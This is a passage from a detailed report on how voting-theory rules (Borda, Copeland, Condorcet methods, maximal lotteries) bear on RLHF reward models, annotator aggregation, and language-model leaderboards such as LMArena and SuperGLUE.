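Their statement holds only with the penalty on large scores. A Condorcet winner among *n* responses wins *n* − 1 contests, but the left side of the equation is a sum of *n* − 1 probabilities that are each below 1, so no finite scores can satisfy it. With the penalty, a solution exists and the order is correct. If annotators split equally on a pair, that pair must count as half a win for each response, since leaving it out would make the sampling uneven.

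Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous one. This is an improvement if the size of a majority should not matter, a question on which Borda and Condorcet disagreed.

### When each pair gets only one label

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF may already follow Copeland, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair. Every share is then 1 or 0 without any change to the method. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the known problems with Borda.

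However, a single label records one annotator's opinion, which may not match the majority's. Suppose that, for each pair of colours, we pick one person at random from the colour example to judge it. Red wins both its contests 40% of the time, and blue wins both of its 36% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. Training follows the Copeland order of the labels, but red comes first more often than blue, the group's Condorcet winner.

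A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 training prompts all ask for a colour, each with one label per pair, and the reward model treats them as identical. About 600 labels will favour blue over red and 400 will favour red over blue. The fit depends on these shares, so it returns to the Borda order and puts red first. The reward model would follow Copeland on each prompt only if it memorised each prompt's labels separately.

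The single-label theorem is therefore correct but explains little about why RLHF succeeds. Reward models are useful because they generalize across prompts, and that generalization also pools the opinions of different annotators.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Some voting rules, such as plurality and IRV, can't be calculated from pairwise comparisons alone because they depend on first places. For example, if one person ranks the candidates B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits one to one. Every pair also splits one to one if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but the first places then go to A and C instead of B and C.

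Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give fixed points for each position in a ranking, only Borda can be calculated from pairwise shares alone. Copeland, which doesn't assign points by position, can also be calculated from these shares. The ballot studies most relevant to RLHF are therefore those that compare Borda with Condorcet methods, whereas much of the disagreement between rules in public elections involves plurality.

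Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on all the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, although the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Copeland's rule would also pick the answer without the grants, because the majority prefers it.

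In another of their examples, Borda does not pick the option that wins by majority and has the highest average value. Option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and option C has a value of 2 for everyone. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, and its average value is 6, against 2.8 for B. But B beats C with 90%, which gives B the highest Borda score.

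Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that no training method can fully solve this problem, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the best possible average value exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. This worst-case bound doesn't measure how much value ordinary training loses.

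### When the reward model has too few features

Borda never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it. A real reward model can make this mistake because it calculates scores from features of the text, so a change that improves one response's score can affect others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They test two conditions:

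- **Pareto optimality**: if every person prefers one response to another, the reward model should rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency**: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit and a wide family of similar methods can fail both conditions, even when every annotator ranks every response. The example below, which follows the idea of their proof, has three responses, A, B and C, and a near-copy of each. The features could be, say, length and politeness, and each person scores responses by their own weights on them.

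| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score for 60% of people | Score for 40% of people | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Copy of A | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Copy of B | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers the copy of C to C, but the fitted model ranks C higher. The model has only two weights, and the many comparisons between clearly different responses mainly determine them. Those comparisons favour a positive weight on the first feature, which lowers the score of C's copy. Ranking C above its copy barely worsens the fit because the two responses are so similar. The model also fails the majority condition, because its ranking differs from the complete ranking that 60% of people share.

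This doesn't contradict the Borda result, which assumes the reward model can give each response any score. A large neural network can learn new features, so it should usually fall between the two cases. Neither proof shows how often real reward models make such mistakes, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but that any rule that scores options by a weighted sum of their features fails Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority winner of each comparison.

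They propose a different rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It considers only rankings that the features allow and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule meets both conditions. It also ranks a response first if most people do, and moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. Annotators can't rank everything in practice, but the rule needs only the majority preference for each pair and the list of unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from samples.

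Later work tries to keep these guarantees with other methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) breaks majority cycles by ignoring some of their contests, but never a unanimous one. It then looks for a reward function that satisfies the remaining constraints. Every solution meets both conditions above, and ranks a response first if it is the Condorcet winner or most people's first choice.

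### Lotteries instead of scores

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it can also follow a voting rule that picks winners at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend **maximal lotteries**. A lottery assigns each response a probability, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it in expected head-to-head votes.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, so blue wins the colour example. The lottery matters when there is a cycle, such as the one from the start of this report, where 40 people rank A, B, C, 35 rank B, C, A and 25 rank C, A, B. A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. The maximal lottery picks A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. Against this lottery, each option wins as many votes as it loses on average, so no option beats it.

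B has the lowest probability here, although it wins the Borda count and more people rank it first than rank C first. The probabilities depend on the margins around the cycle and don't represent each group in proportion to its size.

**Nash learning from human feedback**, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to training. A neural network reads two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first, rather than scoring each response separately. Two language models then compete to write the response that people would prefer. The solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method and several variants approximate maximal lotteries.

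The network can represent a cycle, which scores can't, because each response in the cycle would have to score higher than itself. If a cycle is perfectly symmetrical, standard RLHF gives its responses equal scores, and small chance differences in training may then push the model towards one of them. A maximal lottery would divide the probability equally among them.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, it gives varied responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If a response beats every rival by 51% to 49%, Nash learning always chooses it, and the output doesn't reflect the preferences of the 49%. How well Nash learning protects minorities therefore depends on how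 often there is no Condorcet winner.

### Do cycles become almost certain?

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles will be very common. They prove that if at least three annotators rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof covers impartial culture, in which all rankings are equally likely, and a broader model with unequal weights within fixed limits.

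A calculation shows why this happens under impartial culture. Three people can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If a larger set of responses is divided into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 1-in-18 chance. The chance that the whole set has no cycle is therefore at most (17/18)^*k* for *k* groups. With 150 responses, there are 50 groups and at least a 94% chance of a cycle.

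This can happen with a fixed number of annotators. In the theorem, the number of responses grows, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it as being about a growing pool of annotators.

Liu and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves the chance.

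People's real rankings don't fit impartial culture. Almost all the public elections and music ratings described earlier had a Condorcet winner, and only about 0.4% of the four-film Netflix elections had any cycle. Liu and colleagues say impartial culture is often unrealistic, which is why they extended the proof to unequal weights. But the limits on those weights don't change with the number of responses, so the broader model still excludes groups whose agreement is strong enough to prevent cycles.

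The ballots are also a poor match for annotation, because they mostly come from many people choosing among a few options. The small online polls are a closer match, and more than a quarter of them had no Condorcet winner, though many of those cases may have been ties. Responses from one language model may also be more alike than election candidates, which would make people's preferences among them less predictable.

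Even if cycles are rare, a large enough set of responses will probably contain one. Going by the Netflix figures, about one in a thousand groups of three films forms a cycle. At that rate, 100 responses would contain about 160 cycles, because they form 161,700 groups of three. Nine responses form only 84 groups, so at most about 8% of sets of nine would contain a cycle.

Nine is a realistic number. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its training, in which annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The theorem's conclusion could therefore hold for all the responses a model might write but matter little for the few that annotators compare.

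Standard RLHF can miss the majority's choice even when there is no cycle. In the colour example, scores in the order blue, red, green would agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts red first. How often training misses the majority's choice therefore depends mainly on how often Borda misses it. Cycles add only the cases in which the majority has no clear choice.

### How annotation differs from an election

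In an election, many people choose among a few candidates, and each ballot covers all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that annotators in RLHF see only a small sample of the possible responses, that only a few annotators see each response, and that the annotators may not represent the wider population.

With so few judgments, even a majority is hard to measure. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, a single randomly chosen annotator will choose blue 60% of the time. A majority of three annotators will choose blue only 65% of the time, and asking them costs three times as much. Majority labels can therefore often differ from the population's majority preference, and training on them would follow the Copeland order of a few annotators rather than that of the population.

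The conditions that theorists propose can also leave the reward model unconstrained when few annotators judge each pair. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), annotators may each compare a different set of pairs. But Pareto optimality applies only to pairs on which every annotator has given the same judgment, and pairwise majority consistency needs more than half of all annotators to agree on each pair. With 1,000 annotators and one judgment per pair, neither condition constrains the reward model.

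Unlike an election, a reward model also has to score new responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite some of the traditional conditions to cover unseen responses. Their version of Condorcet consistency compares two responses by the average difference in how much people value them. A minority with strong feelings can therefore outweigh a majority with weak ones, although they present the condition as a form of majority preference. If four students each lose 1 point from reading about Pell Grants and a fifth gains 10, their condition favours including the information, while a majority vote would leave it out.

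## How often would a different rule change what is learned from annotators?

No published study appears to count how often voting rules would pick different responses from the same annotators' rankings. A few public datasets record enough information to do this, but most do not. The closest evidence is from an experiment in which a language model played the voters. Borda and a Condorcet method chose different statements in at least 6% to 13% of runs, depending on the topic. When only three or five people judge each prompt, a different set of annotators would often change the result even under the same rule.

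### What a count would need

Researchers can compare the rules only if several people rank the same three or more responses to a prompt. All the main rules pick the majority's choice when there are only two responses, and the annotator's favourite when there is only one annotator. If annotators give only their first choice, researchers can apply plurality but not Borda, IRV or a Condorcet method.

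In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, each person wrote their own prompts and scored up to four responses. Each prompt therefore has only one person's ranking, with no others to combine it with. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called Community Alignment partly to fill this gap. It has 3,603 annotators from five countries, and at least ten of them judged each of 2,582 prompts. However, they only chose their favourite of four responses rather than ranking all four.

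Plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods all elect any response that a majority of annotators rank first, so first choices can still be used to calculate a minimum rate of agreement between these methods.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the responses annotators can choose from limit what any voting rule can achieve. They looked for responses that reflected traditional or religious values and responses that stressed economic and physical security. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included at least one traditional response 15% of the time, on average, and at least one that stressed security 30% of the time. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Without such a request, an annotator who would prefer a religious answer to a question about grief may never see one, and no voting rule can recover that preference.

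At least two public collections contain the rankings needed. One comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to express a group's common ground. PrefLib has 2,710 files from it, in which groups of five people rank four statements. The system picks a winner by Schulze's method, a Condorcet method. Ranking these statements is much closer to annotation than voting in a mayoral election is, though the statements are not ordinary chatbot responses.

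In the other collection, people ranked four chatbot responses to contested questions, with ties allowed. One question, ranked by 14 people, was whether people should stop eating beef. Seven preferred a balanced overview to an answer that stressed personal freedom, six preferred the reverse, and one ranked the two equally. The overview wins under plurality, IRV, Borda and every Condorcet method. Yet three of these 14 people picked at random would favour the personal-freedom answer over the overview 38% of the time and split evenly 12% of the time. The rules can therefore agree on a result that depends heavily on who took part, though one example can't show how often they agree.

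### What simulated voters suggest

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing a statement that a divided group could accept, using simulated voters rather than people. For each of six political topics, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini simulated 100 Americans with different jobs, religions and politics. It wrote a statement for each one and ranked all 100 statements from each one's point of view. In each run, the researchers drew 20 voters and 20 statements at random, applied every rule to those voters' rankings of those statements, and judged the winners by the preferences of all 100 voters.

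Each winner was judged by whether a group of voters could block it. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members agree that more than 70% of the statements are better. For a group with 60% of the voters, the threshold is 40%. A statement's *critical epsilon* is the smallest amount by which these thresholds would have to rise so that no group could block it, and the best value is zero.

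The table gives the average of this measure over the six topics and, for two of them, how often each rule's winner scored below 0.01. Veto by consumption is a rule designed to pick statements that no group can block.

| Rule | Average critical epsilon | Below 0.01, abortion | Below 0.01, Electoral College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0005 | 95% | 100% |
| Borda | 0.0026 | 87.5% | 85% |
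| Schulze | 0.0047 | 75% | 77.5% |
| IRV | 0.0128 | 65% | 42.5% |
| Plurality | 0.0337 | 45% | 22.5% |
| A random statement | 0.0180 | 58.1% | 71.4% |

Chooi and colleagues don't report how often the rules picked the same statement, but their figures imply a minimum rate of disagreement. A statement's critical epsilon is the same whichever rule picks it. Borda's winner had a critical epsilon below 0.01 in 87.5% of the abortion runs and plurality's in 45%, so the two rules picked different statements in at least 42.5% of those runs. For the Electoral College runs, the minimum is 62.5%.

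The comparison most relevant to RLHF is between Borda and Schulze, whose minimum disagreement rate ranges from 5.6% to 12.5% across the six topics. The true rates are probably higher, since two different statements can both score below 0.01.

Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because 20 voters split their first-place votes among 20 statements. A statement can then win with three or four of those votes even if most other voters rank it near the bottom.

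The measure itself favours rules that protect minorities. A supporter of majority rule could accept all these figures and still prefer Schulze to Borda.

The simulated rankings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When gpt-5-mini scored every statement, with low or medium reasoning effort, its rankings were almost exactly the reverse of the order in which it saw the statements. The researchers instead had it repeatedly pick its ten most and ten least preferred statements. This nearly eliminated the effect of presentation order, but it doesn't show that the model's rankings resemble those of real people.

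Chooi and colleagues found the same order on four sets of real rankings, with Borda the best of the four standard rules and plurality the worst. One set was the Habermas Machine data, in which people ranked statements written by a language model. Another came from elections run by the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation. The other two treated constituencies in Polish local elections and countries in the Eurovision Song Contest as the voters. These results support this order but don't give a rate of disagreement either.

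### One judge and five models

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to test whether more representative annotators produce a different model. They compared five versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

- the base model, with no training on preferences
- one trained on the comparisons of all 1,394 available annotators
- one trained on 230 annotators whom PRISM marks as representative of the United States
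- one trained on a panel of 145 annotators, drawn by a lottery that matched the panel to American adults on seven characteristics
- one trained on all the annotators, with each one weighted by their chance of being on such a panel

Borda, Copeland, Bradley–Terry and Kemeny all ranked these models in the same order, as did two other statistical models of rankings, Plackett–Luce and Mallows. The panel model came first, followed by the American subset, the weighted version, the version trained on everyone and the base model.

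However, GPT-5.2, rather than people, ranked the models' answers. It wrote 3,000 questions based on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to draft, then ranked the five answers to each question five times. All 15,000 rankings come from one judge, so they leave out the conflicts between people that a voting rule has to settle.

Agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than it would be among unrelated methods, because several of them are closely related. Sana and colleagues calculate "Copeland" from the total number of individual wins and losses, which makes it the Borda score on a different scale. The version of Mallows they use has the same best-fitting order as Kemeny by definition. Bradley–Terry also follows a Borda order here because every pair of models appears equally often, although they fitted it to the majority result on each question instead of to every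 ranking.

The choice of annotators did affect the models. GPT-5.2 compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on everyone. It picked the panel model's answers 61.8% of the time but the weighted model's only 52.0% of the time, even though the weights are meant to match the mix of people that the lottery produces on average. Some of the panel model's larger gain may come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training on their comparisons about 20 times. When the researchers shortened the panel model's training so that it changed the model about as much as the other versions' training did, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly.

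### Averages, majorities and single ratings

Other experiments change how researchers combine people's judgments before training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Each response had about three raters, whose ratings on a five-point scale differed in 85% of cases.

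The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and trained seven models on each version with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' responses were. The table shows the average change compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
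| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

People rated responses one at a time, so the experiment doesn't compare voting rules for rankings. But an average reflects how far apart the raters are, while a majority vote discards the minority's ratings. This is similar to the difference between Borda and Copeland.

The amount of data may explain some of the differences. Using every rating gives about three times as much data as using one per response. Requiring full agreement leaves about 15% of the 1,761 responses, or roughly 260. A response may also have no majority rating, for example when two raters disagree or three raters all give different answers.

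The fairest comparison is between averaging and using the first rater, because both give one rating for every response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.083 more than using the first rater did. The majority rating was barely better than the first rater's.

The gap between averaging and majority rating was 0.071, about twice the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's (0.035). The training method had a larger effect. In a separate test that also trained models to be emotionally aware, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

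Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. Their results support keeping more of the ratings if the goal is to reduce toxicity. But a less toxic model does not necessarily reflect the raters' views more faithfully, especially if most of them found a response harmless.

### More than one acceptable answer

A rule that picks one winner can also hide that people would accept several answers. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts. Three people judged three responses to each prompt, and each could accept any number of them.

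Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had at least two responses that were each accepted by at least two people. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner would discard answers with majority support.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses overall. If they had accepted each response at random with a 65% chance, independently of one another, about 80% of the prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. Evidence that people accepted different answers for good reasons therefore has to come from their written explanations, not from this count.

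With only three judges, ties for first place are also common, and the study breaks them arbitrarily. The response labelled A won 57 prompts and B won 36, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall (220 times to 212). The tie-breaking method probably explains much of A's lead.

Participants didn't rank the responses, so it's impossible to tell from these data how often Borda and Copeland would disagree. But if people accept two or three of the answers, a disagreement may matter less to them, since both winners could be acceptable. They may then lose more from training the model to give only one of those answers.

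### Different annotators or a different rule?

As noted earlier, the majority of a small panel can easily differ from the population's. If 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, the chance that a random panel of three picks Y is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen panel picks the less popular response.

| Share of people who prefer X | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators |
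|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 3.4% |

When the annotator population splits 60–40 between two responses, a majority vote needs about 65 annotators to bring the chance of a wrong result down to 5%. Two separate panels of five, both using majority rule, would pick opposite responses 43% of the time.

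By comparison, Borda missed the Condorcet winner in about 4% of Calia and colleagues' political elections, 11% of their union elections and 19% of Hansen's musician ratings. The comparison is rough because those figures concern choices among several options, while the table concerns a single pair. But on closely divided questions, replacing the members of a small panel will probably change the result more often than switching from Borda to a Condorcet method.

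Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, but the effect of a voting rule does not. A reward model that treats similar prompts alike learns from their pooled labels, as in the earlier example of 1,000 colour prompts, so it matters much less which annotator judged each prompt.

Adding annotators can't correct a result that follows from the voting rule itself, such as red's win over blue in the colour example. A reward model would repeat that result on every similar prompt. An unrepresentative pool of annotators can also cause the same error repeatedly, and neither more labels from that pool nor a different voting rule would reliably fix it.

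## Do rankings of language models depend on the aggregation rule?

When one language model beats every rival, most rules put it first, but the order below it varies more often between rules. In analyses of votes from the website LMArena in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first under both a Bradley–Terry ranking and a Condorcet method. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, had no Condorcet winner, and some rules put a language model first while others put the human baseline first.

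The LMArena leaderboard is based on people's comparisons of models' answers, so rules can conflict because people want different things. On SuperGLUE, each test acts as a voter that ranks the models by score, and rules can conflict because models are good at different tasks.

### How LMArena ranks models

A user of LMArena enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and ranks the language models by their scores. It shows models as tied if the margins of error around their scores overlap.

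LMArena shows some pairs of models more often because votes on them reduce the uncertainty most. It corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the chance of choosing that pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. All pairs then have equal total weight, and under that condition a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models in the same order as the Borda count. With enough votes, LMArena's method therefore ranks models by their average share of the vote against all the others.

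It can also fail in the same ways as Borda. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model that beats every rival may not rank first, and that adding a copy of a model can change the order of the others. Both problems arose in the earlier example with three colours, where adding green, which was in effect a slightly worse version of red, lifted red above blue. A developer could sometimes raise a model's rank the same way, by adding a slightly worse version of it.

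The Bradley–Terry method has the advantage of needing fewer votes. Khalaf and colleagues analysed 37,109 votes on 23 models, which form 253 pairs, so there were about 147 votes per pair but more than 3,200 per model. If 55% of users prefer one model to another, the majority of 147 votes will favour the other model about 11% of the time. A model's average share of 3,200 votes has a standard error of less than one percentage point.

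With so few votes per pair, some cycles will arise by chance. If three models are equally good and no pair ties, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle in arena votes is therefore evidence of a real conflict only if each of its three majorities is too large to be a fluke.

### Who wins on LMArena's votes?

Khalaf and colleagues used votes from a public release covering April to July 2025. They kept prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, pooled the votes and calculated the maximal lottery, which gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This can happen only if no other model beats Gemini head-to-head, so there was no cycle at the top.

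However, some of the winner's lead was luck. When they calculated the lottery from 80% of the votes, its win rate was about six percentage points lower on the remaining 20% than on the votes used to calculate it.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a "robust lottery", which maximises its win rate in the language group where it does worst. The lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, it improved results for the worst-served groups and slightly worsened them for the best-served. The same trade-off appeared in HUMAINE, another set of human votes, with people grouped by ethnicity.

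Unlike the usual rules, the robust lottery is designed to protect people who wrote prompts in Chinese as much as people who wrote prompts in English, even though the first group cast only 7% of the votes and the second cast 71%. The fact that the lottery includes four models is therefore not evidence that pooled majorities conflict.

The evidence that language groups disagree is also weak for individual pairs. English-language voters preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash while the other three groups preferred Gemini, based on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. In four of the five most divided pairs, English-language voters preferred one model and the other three groups preferred the other. If every group were evenly split on a pair, chance would produce that pattern about one time in eight. Among 253 pairs, a few dozen close ones would be enough to produce these examples.

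### Whose favourites reach the top?

Haghtalab and colleagues object to any ranking that uses only head-to-head totals. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and 40% rank them in reverse. Every head-to-head contest is then 60–40, and Bradley–Terry ranks the models from A to F. The top three are the three models that the 40% like least.

The researchers construct a second group of users with the same head-to-head results, in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C. The top three suit this group well. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries give the same result for both groups because they use only the head-to-head totals.

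Haghtalab and colleagues therefore test rankings for *local stability*. The top *k* models are stable if no model outside them is preferred to all *k* by more than 1/*k* of users, and a stable ranking must meet this condition for every *k*. In the first group, 40% of users prefer F to all three of the top models, A, B and C. That is more than a third, so the top three are not stable.

The researchers designed two methods for producing stable or nearly stable rankings. One selects groups of models of increasing size, and the other adds one model at a time. Both methods choose which pairs to show each user while they run, so the researchers couldn't apply them directly to votes that LMArena had already collected and simulated users instead.

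They took the 20 highest-ranked models in the same LMArena release and calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking of them for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user had a ranking close to one category's, and larger categories had more users. The table shows the top five from one run in which users' rankings differed little from their category's.

| Place | Bradley–Terry | Increasing groups | One model at a time |
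|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview |
| 3 | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | ChatGPT-4o |
| 4 | o3 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first under all three methods in the runs where users varied more. The changes lower in the ranking are partly arbitrary, because the first new method adds models in groups and doesn't order them within each group.

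When users varied little, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it always passed. Both new methods passed for every list length.

The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably explains the failures. It came first in two categories that together account for about 30% of the users, but it is sixth in the Bradley–Terry ranking. That share is above a quarter and a fifth but below a third, which fits a failure at four and five models but not at three.

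If so, the failures matter less than they seem to. The second-placed models in those two categories were Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, which hold the top two places in the Bradley–Terry ranking. Users whose favourite is missing would therefore usually find their second choice at or near the top. The simulation also treats each category's ranking as exact. The smallest categories supplied only about 2% of the comparisons, so some of the differences between categories are probably due to chance.

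### When language models are the voters

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank one another's answers. They combined the rankings for each question under several rules and compared the results with the models' overall order on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). On a set of general questions, the average Kendall correlation was 0.36 for Kemeny, 0.35 for Borda and 0.32 for Copeland. Individual judges' correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.29, so combining judges helped more than choosing among these three rules did.

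IRV scored −0.24. A rule that combines rankings should not tend to reverse them, so this score may come from a mistake in ordering the eliminated models.

### Tests as voters

Leaderboards that cover many tests usually rank models by average score. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) is an early paper comparing this method with voting rules. It used the public results of 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language tests, and 22 systems on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Both leaderboards include a human baseline, which the paper treated as one of the systems.

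The table compares each rule with the average score. Dowdall gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers started with two random systems, added the others one by one and counted how many additions changed the order of the systems already included. They repeated this 50 times.

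| Rule | Same winner, GLUE | Same winner, SuperGLUE | Shared top seven, GLUE | Shared top seven, SuperGLUE | Order changes, GLUE | Order changes, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | Yes | 100% | 86% | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | Yes | No | 86% | 86% | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Copeland | Yes | No | 86% | 86% | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Yes | Tied | 86% | 71% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | Tied | No | 86% | 57% | 5.3 | 2.0 |

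On GLUE, the language model ERNIE had the highest average score and was the Condorcet winner, and every rule in the table put it first or joint first. SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner. There, ERNIE won on average score and under Borda, while the human baseline won under Copeland, Dowdall and plurality and tied with ERNIE under minimax. In elections, too, the rules agree much more often when there is a Condorcet winner.

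The human baseline also rose from 15th to second on GLUE under Dowdall, and tied for first under plurality. Both rules heavily reward ranking first on individual tests, which people did on a few, although their average score was lower than that of many systems. A claim that machines had overtaken people on these tests could therefore depend on the aggregation rule.

Under average scores, adding a system never changes the order of the others, because each average depends only on that system's results. But averaging requires points on different tests to be comparable. Under Borda, about a quarter of the additions changed the order of the other systems. Under Copeland, about one in ten did on GLUE and one in twenty on SuperGLUE.

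Rofin and colleagues also report low correlations between the full rankings, but at least one of these figures must be wrong. On SuperGLUE, Borda and the average had the same top five and the same bottom seven, so they agree on the order of at least 155 of the 231 pairs of systems. Kendall's τ must therefore be at least 0.34, but the paper gives 0.24. The shares of top systems in the table are a more reliable guide to how far the rankings differ.

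The choice of tests can matter as much as the rule. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 SuperGLUE systems could each win or tie every head-to-head contest if the tests were weighted in that system's favor. T5, for example, does so when two tests each get half the weight and the others get none.

### Questions as voters

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) treats each test question as a voter and proposes combining the results with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. Each option has a strength, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. The model then chooses second place from the remaining options in the same way.

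They compared several methods with ranking by average score on four existing leaderboards. The first two in the table cover language models, and the last two cover models that also process images. The figures are Kendall correlations.

| Leaderboard | Borda | Dowdall | Bradley–Terry | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| HELM | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
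| VHELM | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.95 means two methods order 2.5% of pairs differently, while a correlation of 0.08 means they order 46% differently. Ghosh and colleagues say Plackett–Luce has an advantage because it allows for uncertainty.

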